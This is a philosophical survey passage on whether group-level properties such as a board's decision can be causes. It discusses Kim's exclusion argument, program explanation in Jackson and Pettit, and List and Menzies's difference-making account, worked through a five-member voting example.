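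Sawyer's own research on improvised theatre raises another problem for his argument. The actors have no script, and each contribution limits what the next actor can sensibly do, until a scene emerges that nobody planned. Sawyer described eight improvisation games, each with its own rules, and reported regularities that explained many of the patterns in the dialogue. If the actors' contributions are that orderly, they aren't wildly disjunctive. Sawyer wrote in 2004 that an individualistic explanation can be appropriate when the individual properties underlying a social property are "meaningfully related", and Cresswell argues that the theatre research meets this condition.

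Yet Sawyer held that the emerging scene constrained the actors, and Cresswell finds that part of the research convincing. Cresswell advises discarding wild disjunction and keeping social causation. This is consistent, but social causation then needs a different defence.

### Kim's dilemma about disjunctive kinds

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Kim questioned whether a wildly disjunctive property can be a cause. His example was jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade ever tested was green, but all of them were jadeite. The tests would give us little reason to expect nephrite to be green. So "all jade is green" does not gain support from its instances as a law should, because the name "jade" covers two different kinds of mineral.

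Kim's reasoning poses a dilemma for anyone who holds that a group property is irreducible when that property has several realizers and seems to produce some effect.

- If the realizers differ in the causal powers that matter for the effect, the group property is not a unified cause. Observing what one realizer does gives no reason to expect the same of another.
- If the realizers do not differ in those powers, they have something in common that accounts for the effect, and the group property reduces to that common feature.

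The board's decision falls under the second option. All 16 lists close the plant because each contains at least three yes votes, so the decision seems to reduce to that condition. The decision can still have effects if it is identical with the condition. If it is distinct, the condition is a rival cause that is harder to dismiss than any exact list.

The first option is a real danger for the hostile policy. Suppose an economist finds that companies facing hostile rivals cut their investment, but all her cases are price wars. She shouldn't assume that a company will respond the same way when a rival recruits its engineers. If the responses differ, she should split the category, much as Archer distinguished centralized from decentralized education systems because they changed differently.

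But if the responses turn out to be the same, Kim would infer that the various hostile policies share something. Perhaps what they share is that each convinces the rival's managers that someone is trying to ruin them. That is an effect on outsiders, though, and the hostile company's own members may have nothing in common that corresponds to it. The second half of the dilemma therefore requires a further premise, that whatever the realizers share can be expressed in terms of the members. This premise is true of the board, but it has to be argued for in the case of a standing policy. Widening the base to include the outsiders changes what the policy is supposed to reduce to.

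The title of Loewer's (2009) *Why is there anything except physics?* comes from a question Fodor asked while defending the special sciences against Kim. Fodor thought there were clearly reliable regularities whose underlying mechanisms vary greatly, but he found it puzzling that there should be. Such regularities are often less puzzling in organised groups, because people arrange for the differences in mechanism not to matter. Company secretaries record whether a motion passed, and managers carry it out without asking who voted for it. An individualist can fairly reply that these arrangements consist of what other individuals do, but the arrangements still explain how different votes have the same effect.

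### Greve's objection and Sawyer's reply

Greve (2012), in *Emergence in Sociology*, argues that Sawyer cannot use Fodor to answer Kim, because Fodor's case for irreducibility rests on assumptions incompatible with any systematic account of downward causation. Sawyer's fourth claim, that no regularity connects a social property with the individual states that realize it, is indeed in tension with his sixth, which requires social properties to affect individuals in some orderly way.

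Sawyer could answer that the fourth claim is about states at the same time and the sixth is about what happens next. This removes the formal contradiction but doesn't help him much. Suppose a hostile policy regularly leads to a trade dispute, which is another social property with a wild disjunction of realizers. From the regularity we can infer that some realizer of a trade dispute will occur, but not which one, so it doesn't connect the policy with any particular thing individuals will do. Sawyer would still lack a regularity that runs from the social property down to individuals. Greve concludes that Fodor's argument is compatible with individualism, though not with nonreductive individualism.

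Sawyer's *Response to “Emergence in Sociology”* (2012) offered improvised dialogues and social networks as empirical examples of irreducible group properties. Sawyer also held that some regularities between levels would not destroy sociology's autonomy, and that pure theory cannot settle the nature of social causation. Greve accepted the point about regularities but replied that autonomy then becomes a matter of degree. He agreed that the nature of social causation is partly an empirical question, but denied that Sawyer's examples refute the metaphysical premises of Kim's argument.

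Greve has the stronger argument here. Studying more theatre companies could show how regular the connection is between a scene and the actors' contributions, but not which of the two caused the next line, since Kim can accept all the same observations.

### Are groups even the same things as their members?

Tobias Hansson Wahlberg argued in 2017 that the social sciences are irreducible, but for reasons unrelated to multiple realization. Fodor's followers in social science usually assume that each particular group is identical with some collection of individuals, and deny only that social *properties* match individual ones. Hansson Wahlberg rejects the identity because a team can gain and lose members, whereas a particular collection of people cannot, and because the people usually existed before they formed the team. A philosopher might avoid these objections by treating a team as a series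 of collections that exist at successive times.

His main objection is that two groups can have exactly the same members. In 1905 the law professor William Jethro Brown pointed out that the same people may register two companies, which the law treats as distinct. If each company were identical with those people, the companies would be identical with each other. Similarly, if the five board members also make up the whole committee of a tennis club, their vote to raise the club's fees is not a decision of the board. Dividing the groups into temporal stages doesn't answer the objection if they share all their members for as long as they exist.

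It follows, Hansson Wahlberg argues, that "is a team" is true of the team but never of the people in it. The predicate therefore cannot apply to the same things as a predicate about individuals, so reduction fails without any appeal to disjunctions. One could try to distinguish the two groups by counting the members' obligations and commitments as parts of each group, but he doubts that reductionists would want such abstract relations as literal parts of anything.

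This is a good argument against identifying a group with its members, but it rules out reduction only in the strong sense that requires identities. We can still derive what the board decided from the votes and the rules. Hansson Wahlberg also grants that many different arrangements can underlie one social property in a weaker sense, in which facts about individuals ground facts about groups. The exclusion argument needs only this weaker sense, because each of the 16 lists settles the board's decision whether or not the board is identical with five people. He does not claim to have shown that irreducible groups exist. If existing requires making a causal difference, he says, their defenders must still show that groups can do things that their interrelated members cannot.

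### Why irreducibility does not settle causation

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates two claims that reductionists commonly make, that physics can explain every single occurrence that a higher-level science can explain and that physics can explain every higher-level law. Sober criticizes the use of multiple realization against reductionism, and his distinction also shows that multiple realization has little bearing on exclusion. Wild disjunctions make it difficult to state general laws, but the exclusion argument is about single cases. A single plant closure has just one realizer, in which the first, second and fourth members voted yes and the others voted no, so no disjunction appears in the argument.

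A successful argument for irreducibility would even establish Kim's premise that a group's properties are distinct from its members' properties. If a group's hostile policy doesn't reduce to anything its members do, the policy and the members' conduct are two candidate causes of the same harm, and Kim can ask what the policy adds. A property that does reduce can still be a cause.

Another argument from multiple realization does not depend on wildness. In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) hold that social scientists need non-reductionist explanations when a regularity is robust to changes in how individuals realize it. The board meets this condition even though its 16 realizers are tidy.

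## Program explanation: group-level properties that work through members

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit built a theory of explanation on this kind of robustness. They accept that the members' votes alone bring about the closure, but think the board's decision can still explain it. In their terms, the votes are causally *efficacious* and the decision is causally *relevant*. They compare a relevant property to a computer program, which ensures that the machine goes through suitable electrical states without being one of them.

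Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* defines a higher-level property as programming for an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to the effect, in one form or another, and any other possible realizer would have done the same. A *program explanation* cites such a property.

For example, Fred coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor. Fred's cough produces the annoyance, but the fact that *someone* coughed programs for it, because the conductor would have been just as annoyed if anyone else had coughed. A person told only that Fred had coughed might think the conductor was annoyed because it was Fred.

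In another of their examples, a woman dies when her metal ladder touches a power line. The free electrons in the metal make the ladder both conductive and opaque. The ladder's conductivity programs for her death, since anything that made the ladder a good conductor would have let the current through. Its opacity does not, because a dry wooden ladder is also opaque, and she would probably have survived using one.

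The board's decision programs for the plant's closure. The actual list of votes closed the plant, but any of the other 15 lists that yield the same decision would have closed it too.

### Programming and supervenient causation

Kim earlier called higher-level causation "supervenient causation". According to *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (Demeter 2002), one higher-level property is a supervenient cause of another if each depends on a lower-level property and the lower-level property underlying the first causes the one underlying the second. On this account, the board's decision is a supervenient cause of the closure, because the votes that fixed the decision caused the events that made up the closure.

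This definition depends only on the actual realizer, so it is too broad. The ladder's opacity would be a supervenient cause of the woman's death, since the electrons that made the ladder opaque also killed her. Similarly, the board's division would be a supervenient cause of the plant's closure, since the three-to-two vote that divided the board also closed the plant. But the division does not program for the closure, because 30 of the 32 possible lists divide the board and half of those keep the plant open.

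Kim nevertheless wrote that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from his own proposal, and Jackson agreed with him. Demeter argues that both were wrong because the two accounts are incompatible. Kim assumed that a thing's higher-level properties depend only on its own parts. Jackson and Pettit devised their account for beliefs whose content depends partly on the believer's surroundings, which means that two people with identical brains could believe different things. Group decisions also depend partly on surroundings. Five people who raise their hands decide something for a company only if the law and the company's articles, which are not parts of those people, make them its board.

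Demeter is right that the accounts differ, but "incompatible" seems too strong a word for their definitions. Both require the actual realizer to bring about the effect, and Pettit adds a condition about the realizers that could have occurred instead.

The strictness of that condition has varied. Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, quote an earlier version, from 1993, in which Pettit required only that *most* of the possible realizers generally produce the effect. The difference matters for the board. Suppose again that the first, second and fourth members vote yes, so that all five descriptions in this table are true of the vote.

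| Description of the vote | Lists that fit it | Of these, lists that close the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first, second and fourth members vote yes | 4 | 4 |
| At least three members vote yes | 16 | 16 |
| The first and second members vote yes | 8 | 7 |
| At least two members vote yes | 26 | 16 |
| The board is divided | 30 | 15 |

If every realizer of a description must lead to closure, only the first two descriptions program for it. If it is enough that most realizers do, the next two descriptions program for it as well. The strict version works better for the board, because "at least two members voted yes" poorly explains why a plant closed when closing it took three votes. Social scientists will often need the looser version, since few of their generalizations hold without exception.

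### Explanatory ecumenism

Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, hold that detailed and coarse explanations give different information about the same causal history, and that neither is better for every purpose. They offer this view, explanatory ecumenism, as an alternative to the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is better, other things being equal. They cite the social theorist Jon Elster, for whom "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself", and Michael Taylor, who held a similar view.

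For example, suppose someone heats water in a sealed flask until the flask cracks. We can explain the crack by citing the particular molecule that struck the glass hard enough to break it, or by citing the fact that the water was boiling, which made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. The first explanation gives more detail about what happened in this flask, but from the second we learn that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed, and that other flasks treated the same way will probably crack too.

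Jackson and Pettit apply the same reasoning to unemployment and crime. Suppose many people in a city lose their jobs and crime rises. An individual explanation might trace how each offender came to commit a crime. One man, for example, lost his job, ran out of money, knew of an unlocked warehouse and stole from it. A structural explanation is that unemployment made it likely that enough people would have the motive and opportunity to commit more crimes, whoever they turned out to be.

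The police need the individual explanation to find the thief, and the owner needs it to know which door to lock. But they cannot tell from it whether there would have been less crime if this man had kept his job, since someone else might have robbed the warehouse. With the structural explanation, the city government can expect more crime after the next round of layoffs without knowing who will commit it. The government can also see that finding work for a few known offenders may hardly change the total.

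However, this does not mean that creating jobs would bring crime back down. A program explanation describes what happens when the property is present, and crime might stay high for some other reason, such as cuts to the police. The explanation also holds only in certain circumstances. The same rise in unemployment might have little effect on crime in a city with generous benefits.

Anyone who knows about the board's decision can predict the closure without knowing who voted for it. But someone who wanted to prevent the closure would need to know how each member planned to vote. Persuading one supporter to change sides would be enough if the vote was going to be three to two, while a unanimous vote would require persuading three.

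Ross (2023) describes a continuing dispute over structural and individual explanations of patterns in health, behaviour and the economy. Ecumenism does not settle which structures program for which outcomes, or whether structures generally explain in this way. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) draws on historical work in quantitative sociology to criticize both the programming view and the view that social structures are constraints on individuals.

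### Can a decision ensure its realizer without causing it?

Pettit says that a programming property ensures that some lower-level property will be there to produce the effect, but does not cause it to be there. Macdonald and Macdonald find this mysterious. If the decision and the votes are two separate events, it is hard to see how the decision could ensure the votes without causing them, and the only apparent reason to deny that it causes them is to avoid overdetermination. If they are one event, there is no mystery, but the decision then causes the effect just as much as the votes do. Macdonald and Macdonald prefer this second option and treat a single event as an instance of both the higher-level and the lower-level property.

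The board's decision to close the plant ensures that at least three members voted yes without causing them to, just as owning a pet ensures that someone owns a cat, a dog or some other animal without causing her to own it. But this comparison favours the Macdonalds' option. If she owns a cat, her pet is the cat, so it would be odd to say that the cat scratched the sofa and the pet did not.

Pettit objects that if a belief and a brain state are one occurrence, the belief might have its effects only because it is a brain state and not because it is a belief. The board's meeting, likewise, might have closed the plant because it contained those votes and not because it contained a decision. The objection is fair, and the Macdonalds accept that being one occurrence is not enough to show that the higher-level property is causally relevant.

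Unemployment, the best-known social example, fits the account of non-causal ensuring less well than the board does. It can fit Pettit's definition, because its realizer is a particular set of people without work, and other sets of the same size might have led to as much crime. But the thief's motive is not part of the unemployment rate. Losing his job gave him the motive, which is an ordinary causal step. The flask raises a similar difficulty, because the molecule that breaks the glass is only one of the many whose motion makes up the boiling. Macdonald and Macdonald set the flask aside on the grounds that it is not a case of a property programming for its own realizer.

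Fodor also asks why different realizers should all have the same effect. For minds, Pettit appeals to design by evolution and perhaps by culture. The Macdonalds reply that natural selection favours properties because of their effects, so this appeal seems to assume that the higher-level properties have effects. A company's rules explain why different realizers of a board's decision have the same effect, but they don't show that the decision has effects of its own.

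### Kim's criticism and Pettit's reply

Kim held that an explanation is causal only if what it cites causes what it explains. On Jackson and Pettit's own account, the decision did not produce the closure. So by Kim's standard, citing the decision only tells us that the closure had some efficacious cause, much as a detective might tell us that one of 16 suspects is guilty. Kim called this "informational relevance" and thought that counting it as causal explanation "would merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation". He also thought that only an overdetermined event could have two complete and independent causal explanations. Thalos (1998), in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, similarly argues that Jackson and Pettit offer no importantly new treatment of the metaphysical problem about the social sciences.

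Pettit replies that a program explanation gives information that the full story of the actual process leaves out. Jackson and Pettit borrow Hilary Putnam's example of a rigid cube with one-inch sides that will not go through a round hole one inch across. A physicist could follow every particle in the cube and show that this particular cube could not get through. The geometric explanation is more general. The diagonal of each face is √2 inches, or about 1.41, so no rigid cube of that size would fit, whatever its material. Pettit adds that his account describes how causes at different levels are related "in the objective arrangement of things", and not merely how we find out about them.

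This answers the comparison with the detective. Once the detective has identified the culprit, it no longer matters that there were 16 suspects. But someone who knows exactly how each member voted still learns something when she hears that any other majority would have closed the plant. An individualist, however, could work this out from the voting rule and the way the managers respond to votes. Kim could also accept it and still deny that the decision produced anything.

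Demeter tries to make relevance properly causal by counting a property as a cause if it raises the chance of the effect. The decision passes this test, since it raises the chance of closure from near zero to near certainty. But if raising the chance of an effect is enough to cause it, Jackson and Pettit no longer have a reason to say that only the votes are causes. The Macdonalds make the same point about theories on which an effect depends counterfactually on its causes.

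A different worry is that the model finds causes too easily. *Playing Pong with the Mind?* applies it to the video game Pong and concludes that it identifies causation even where one event intuitively has no influence on the other. On the screen, a ball seems to bounce because it hits a bat, but the machine's circuits control where the ball goes next. The difficulty is real, but how serious it is depends on what we mean by the ball hitting the bat. If we mean the lights on the screen, they don't produce the ball's next position, so they don't program for it. If we mean the circuit state that represents the ball and bat as touching, that state does produce the bounce, so it is no longer obvious that the hit has no influence.

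### Relevance all the way down

In this model, a group-level property is relevant only because something at a lower level produces the effect. The decision to close would explain nothing if the votes that made it up had no effect on the plant. This does not favor individualism, because the members' votes are likewise relevant only because of what happens in their brains. As Demeter reports, only properties at the most fundamental physical level would, strictly speaking, be efficacious, and nearly all the explanations people give would be program explanations.

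Jackson and Pettit therefore also allow a relative use of the distinction. The votes are efficacious relative to the board's decision, and neural states are efficacious relative to the votes. Demeter argues that this makes sense even if physics has no lowest level, whereas Kim's supervenient causation requires one. Kim sometimes denied that his account had this requirement. The relative use avoids Block's worry that all causal powers might drain away, but it also means that calling the votes efficacious gives them no absolute privilege over the decision.

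Jackson and Pettit agree with Kim that the decision does not produce the closure alongside the votes, so they avoid overdetermination without refuting the exclusion argument. But they deny that the votes make an explanation in terms of the decision redundant. That is enough to justify much of what social scientists say about groups, but perhaps not enough for List and Pettit's theory of group agency, which requires a group's beliefs and aims to guide its actions. Pettit could answer that programming for an action is a way of guiding it, and he and List rely on programming when they hold a group and its members jointly responsible. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks that a group's attitudes can guide an action only by producing it.

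Programming also does not single out the decision, because the fact that the first, second and fourth members voted yes programs for the closure too, as the table shows. If one of those three had voted no, the plant might still have closed with another member's support, but without a majority it would have stayed open. Pettit's definition of programming does not cover what happens when a property is absent, but his definition of *making a difference* does. A property makes a difference to an effect only if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence.

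## Difference-making causes and the List–Menzies result

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's crimson shade was enough to make her peck, and its redness supervenes on that shade, so Kim's exclusion principle implies that its redness did not cause the peck. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo instead held that citing red is at least better than citing the exact shade, and more strongly that only the claim about red is true in this case. Someone who heard that the exact shade made the pigeon peck might wrongly expect her to ignore a scarlet target.

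A *proportional* cause is as specific as its effect requires and no more. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise using screening off. A candidate cause x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Redness screens off crimson, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a target that was red but not crimson. Having a colour does not screen off redness, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue target.

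Yablo applies this test only where one candidate includes the other, as being crimson includes being red. Without that restriction, hardly any cause would pass. For example, a letter telling the plant's manager to stop production screens off the board's decision, since the plant would have closed if the letter had gone out without any decision. Yet the decision clearly played a part. Yablo estimates that if each candidate has an even chance of screening off any other, the unrestricted test would eliminate both candidates in a pair 56 per cent of the time, and all the candidates in a group of five 98 per cent of the time.

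### A test for difference-makers

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), List and Menzies turned proportionality into a general test. Yablo had assumed that mental properties are related to neural ones as red is to crimson, with the connection holding in every possible world. List and Menzies wanted to allow for supervenience that holds only in worlds like ours in certain respects. This weaker supervenience fits the board, because its members' votes guarantee a decision only under a particular rule.

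On their account, the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

1. G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present.
2. G is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

For the pigeon, the relevantly similar situations are those in which she has had the same training, sees targets in the same setting and is under no other influence that might make her peck. Pettit's definition of making a difference is very close to this one.

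Condition 1 rules out causes that are not specific enough, and condition 2 rules out causes that are too specific. List and Menzies illustrate this with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures an illness at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers.

| Candidate cause | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dose above 50 mg | Fails, because 100 mg does not cure | Holds |
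| A dose of at least 150 mg | Holds | Holds |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | Holds | Fails, because 200 mg also cures |

Their main example is an experiment that Woodward had already discussed in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008). Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech hoped to develop prostheses that paralysed people could control by intending to move. They recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things, and wrote a program that used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The program was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

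Many different sequences of neural firing give the same average rate, so a monkey's intention to reach for fruit has many possible realizers. List and Menzies argue that the intention made a difference to the reach but the exact sequence did not. If that sequence had not occurred, a slightly different one would have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. This is plausible, but recordings alone cannot show what a monkey would have done if its neurons had fired in a different order. List and Menzies acknowledge that this is an assumption, and they spend the rest of their paper explaining what depends on it.

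### Which situations are similar enough?

To define similarity, List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. The theory arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the most similar worlds in the smallest spheres. "If P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in every P-world (every world where P is the case) within the smallest sphere that contains any P-worlds. These are the *closest* P-worlds, and there can be more than one. The two conditions for making a difference then become two counterfactuals:

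- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

We can treat the board's 32 voting profiles as the possible worlds, holding the rule and the staff's behaviour fixed, and measure the distance between two profiles by the number of votes that differ. As before, the first, second and fourth members vote yes and the plant closes. Five profiles differ from this one by a single vote. In three of them a yes voter has switched sides, so the vote is two to three and the plant stays open. In the other two a no voter has switched, so the vote is four to one and the plant still closes.

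List and Menzies rule out evaluating the counterfactuals by reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Suppose the decision leads both to the closure and to a press release. Reasoning backwards, we would conclude that without the press release there would have been no decision, and therefore no closure, which would make the press release look like a cause of the closure.

List and Menzies depart from Lewis in one respect. Lewis placed the actual world alone in the innermost sphere (*strong centring*). They require only that every sphere contain the actual world (*weak centring*), so other worlds may share the innermost sphere and count as being as close to the actual world as it is to itself.

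Strong centring would make condition 1 trivial, as Jäger (2021) also explains in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. If F and G are both present in the actual world, the actual world would be the only closest F-world, and G is present there. So condition 1 could never show that an actual property was not specific enough.

For example, with strong centring, the property "at least two members vote yes" would make a difference to the closure. The plant did close, and it would have stayed open in the nearest profiles with fewer than two yes votes. But if the innermost sphere includes the profiles one change away, it includes three in which exactly two members vote yes and the plant stays open, so condition 1 fails, as it should.

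List and Menzies give two other reasons for weak centring. Lewis himself warned that not every difference between worlds should count, and worlds that differ from ours only in ways that don't count belong in the innermost sphere. They also think strong centring treats true and false suppositions too differently. Suppose someone's tea would taste sweet if she stirred in sugar. It does not follow that it would taste sweet if she stirred in sugar and castor oil. Yet strong centring makes this inference valid whenever she actually adds both. People use such conditionals to decide what to do, before they know which suppositions will come true, so List and Menzies think the validity of the inference should not depend on which ones do.

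### The revised exclusion principle

If causes are difference-makers, Kim's exclusion principle is false. When a pigeon trained to peck at red targets pecks at a crimson one, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but its being red, which supervenes on its being crimson, makes the difference.

Kim would object that by causation he meant production. List and Menzies reply that he never explained what production is. Woodward had suggested that c produces e if e would follow c under a wide range of background conditions. On that definition, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his failure to become pregnant, although he would not have become pregnant without it. The example shows that reliable sufficiency is not causation, but it doesn't refute theories on which production is a physical process or a transfer of energy. List and Menzies later add, in *My brain made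 me do it* (2017), that scientists who find in a controlled experiment that one thing makes a difference to another usually take this as evidence of causation, without looking for some further causal "oomph".

A defender of exclusion might still think that two *difference-makers* at different levels must compete. List and Menzies therefore formulate a revised principle, that if one property supervenes on another, distinct property, they do not both make a difference to the same effect. They state it in two equivalent forms:

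- Upwards: if a property causes an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
- Downwards: if a property causes an effect, no distinct property that realizes it causes that effect.

The debate had focused on upwards exclusion, in which the votes would prevent the decision from counting as a cause. In *downwards exclusion*, the decision prevents the exact list of votes from counting as a cause. Downwards exclusion differs from downward causation, in which a group's decision causes its members to do something.

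### When both levels make a difference

Suppose N realizes M in the actual world, and B is the effect. M could be a board's decision, N the exact list of votes and B the closure. List and Menzies prove that M and N *both* make a difference to B if and only if all three of these conditions hold:

- (i) B is present in all the closest M-worlds.
- (ii) B is absent in all the closest not-M-worlds.
- (iii) B is absent in all the closest not-N-worlds that are M-worlds.

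Conditions (i) and (ii) together mean that M makes a difference to B. So it remains to prove that, if M makes a difference to B, N does too if and only if (iii) holds. The proof uses the facts that N is present in the actual world and that every N-world is an M-world.

First, B must be present in all the closest N-worlds. The actual world contains both M and N, so the closest M-worlds and the closest N-worlds are all in the innermost sphere. Every N-world is an M-world, so the closest N-worlds are among the closest M-worlds. By (i), B is present in all the closest M-worlds, and therefore in all the closest N-worlds. The realizer therefore satisfies condition 1 of the test whenever the property it realizes does.

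Second, B must be absent from all the closest not-N-worlds. Every world without M is also a world without N, so the closest not-N-worlds are at least as close as the closest not-M-worlds. If some of the closest not-N-worlds also lack M, they are among the closest not-M-worlds, and B is absent from them by (ii). In the remaining closest not-N-worlds, M has a different realizer. So B is absent from all the closest not-N-worlds exactly when it is absent from these remaining ones, which is condition (iii).

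It follows that distinct properties at two levels can both make a difference to the same effect, so even the revised exclusion principle is not true in general. But M and N can both make a difference to B only if M has its actual realizer in every closest M-world. Suppose the innermost sphere contains a world in which M has a different realizer. By (i), B has to be present in that world. But that world is also one of the closest not-N-worlds, so by (iii) B has to be absent from it, which is a contradiction.

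### The two directions of exclusion

Downwards exclusion occurs if and only if M makes a difference to B and B is present in at least one of the closest not-N-worlds that are M-worlds. The second condition means that some small change in how M is realized would leave B in place. List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and B *realization-insensitive* if it meets this condition, and *realization-sensitive* if B is absent from all such worlds.

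Upwards exclusion occurs if and only if N makes a difference to B and at least one of these is true:

- B is absent in some closest M-world that is not an N-world.
- B is present in some closest not-M-world outside the smallest sphere that contains a not-N-world.

In the first case, M is not enough for the effect. For example, if a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson things, a target's being crimson makes a difference to her pecking, but its being red doesn't.

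In the second case, the effect would have occurred without M. Suppose all five board members vote to close the plant. The manager acts only on unanimous votes for closure, but if the board rejected closure, the owner would overrule it and close the plant herself. The plant would stay open after a four-to-one vote, so the unanimous vote makes a difference to whether it closes. The board's decision to close doesn't, because the plant would also have closed if the board had decided against it.

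A property can exclude both more specific and more general properties as causes. Suppose someone waves for a taxi. List and Menzies count her intention to wave for a taxi as the cause, not the exact neural state that realized it, because she would still have waved for one if a slightly different neural state had realized the same intention. Jäger also considers her more general intention to wave. She might have had that intention because she saw a friend across the street, and then she would not have waved for a taxi. So the intention to wave for a taxi excludes both the neural state and the more general intention.

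### Testing the board

Suppose first that the staff carry out any majority decision. The decision to close then makes a difference to the closure, because the plant closes in all the closest profiles with a majority for closure and stays open in the closest profiles without one. There are three closest profiles without a majority, each with two yes votes.

The exact list of votes does not make a difference to whether the plant closes. If the members had not voted exactly as they did, the votes might have matched any of the five profiles that differ by one vote, and in two of those the vote is four to one and the plant would still have closed. This is downwards exclusion, and the result is the same whether the innermost sphere contains only the actual profile or also those five.

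It also does not depend on the vote being close. If all five members had voted yes, the five nearest other profiles would all be four to one, and the plant would close in each. The decision would still make a difference, because the plant would stay open if three members changed their votes.

Now suppose that the company's rules require unanimity and all five vote yes. Only this list of votes amounts to a decision to close, so condition (iii) has no other such list to apply to. The decision and the list both pass the test. However, List and Menzies represent a property by the set of worlds in which it is present, and here the decision and the list are present in exactly the same profiles. With the rule held fixed, they are therefore one property, and the case doesn't show two distinct causes coexisting.

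Suppose instead that the majority rule applies but the staff have privately agreed to close the plant only if the first, second and fourth members vote yes and the other two vote no. Whether the group's decision makes a difference then depends on which voting profiles the innermost sphere contains. If it contains the actual profile and those that differ from it by one vote, it includes two other majorities for closure, and the staff would not close the plant in either case. The decision therefore fails condition 1, while the exact list of votes passes both conditions, so this is upwards exclusion. But if the innermost sphere contains only the actual profile, the decision also passes both conditions, and two distinct properties make a difference.

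| Rule and staff | Innermost sphere | Does the decision make a difference? | Does the exact list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule; staff act on any majority | Actual profile only, or up to one changed vote | Yes | No |
| Unanimity rule; staff act on any decision | Actual profile only, or up to one changed vote | Yes | Yes, but it is the same property |
| Majority rule; staff act on one exact list | Actual profile only | Yes | Yes |
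| Majority rule; staff act on one exact list | Up to one changed vote | No | Yes |

The last row gives the more sensible result for the private agreement, because staff who would ignore 15 of the 16 ways of reaching a decision are not responding to the decision. But the formal theory does not specify whether the innermost sphere should extend to zero, one or two changed votes, and Jäger objects to leaving this open.

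Staff rarely make such agreements, but upwards exclusion is common when the effect is more detailed, such as minutes that record how each member voted. The exact list of votes makes a difference to those minutes, and the decision doesn't. The same group vote can therefore involve downwards exclusion for the closure and upwards exclusion for the minutes. List and Menzies similarly suggest that coarsely described effects are likely to have coarse causes, while some effects require more detailed ones.

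The first member's yes vote is only part of the list and does not guarantee a decision to close, so the revised principle does not settle whether her vote competes with the decision. Her vote still has to pass the test for difference-making. If the innermost sphere contains only the actual profile, her vote passes, because the board would have rejected closure if she alone had switched. If the sphere also includes profiles one change away, her vote fails, because in two of them she votes yes but another supporter switches to no, and the plant stays open. Downwards exclusion of the list therefore does not, by itself, exclude the individual votes.

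In this model, "the board decides to close the plant" and "at least three members vote yes" are true in the same 16 profiles, so either both pass the difference-making test or neither does. The result favours both over the exact list of votes, but it cannot show that the cause is anything more than a fact about the members' votes.

### How common is downwards exclusion?

List and Menzies think that most higher-level causal relations are realization-insensitive. Their main reason is that people are reluctant to accept causal claims that would fail if circumstances had been slightly different. They support this with two of Lewis's examples, which Woodward later developed. Shooting someone at point-blank range with a large-calibre bullet would kill him under almost any ordinary circumstances, so we readily say that the shot caused his death. Now suppose Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation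 that gets one candidate a job over another. The other candidate takes a job in a distant city, marries someone she meets there, and has descendants who would otherwise never have existed. They eventually die, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the causal chain.

The circumstances we should vary depend partly on the field. Economists, for example, sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to hold regardless of what people know or what things cost. List and Menzies suggest that sciences other than physics typically require their causal relations to hold however the higher-level cause is physically realized. If so, the conditions for downwards exclusion are generally met.

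This conflicts with Kim's causal inheritance principle, on which a higher-level property gets its causal powers from its realizer. On List and Menzies's account, where exclusion holds, a higher-level property can make a difference to an effect only if its realizer does not. *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (Menzies and List 2010) defends on similar grounds the view that higher-level properties have different causal powers from their realizers. The word "powers" can mislead here, because the list of votes still suffices for the closure. It fails only the second half of the test, that the plant would have stayed open without it.

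How people speak about causes is better evidence for insensitivity than for exclusion. In experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, most participants who read about a kind with two realizers credited both the kind and the realizer with causing the general effect. People may well want causes to be robust without thinking that a robust cause prevents its realizer from also being a cause.

### Exclusion as a question about particular systems

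Philosophers on both sides had generally assumed that they could determine whether the exclusion principle is true by reflecting on the concept of causation. List and Menzies conclude that it is true of some systems and false of others, so we have to examine each one. If a system contains some downwards exclusion, then at least some of its higher-level properties are causes in their own right, as nonreductive physicalists believe. If it contains only upwards exclusion, and no higher-level causes that coexist with lower-level ones, then nonreductive physicalism is false of it. In other cases, the theorem is compatible with both reductive and nonreductive views.

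In their 2017 paper, List and Menzies use this result against the argument that people lack free will because their brains cause their actions. If "cause" means that a brain state is sufficient for an action, the person's intention can still make the difference. If it means that the brain state itself makes the difference, the sceptic has to show this for every action, and showing that a brain state is sufficient does not establish it. An individualist who argues that the decision didn't close the plant because the members' votes did has to choose between the same two meanings. The exact list of votes was sufficient for the closure, but that does not rule out the decision as a cause. If the list had made the difference, it might have ruled out the decision, but it didn't make the difference, because the staff would have acted on any majority.

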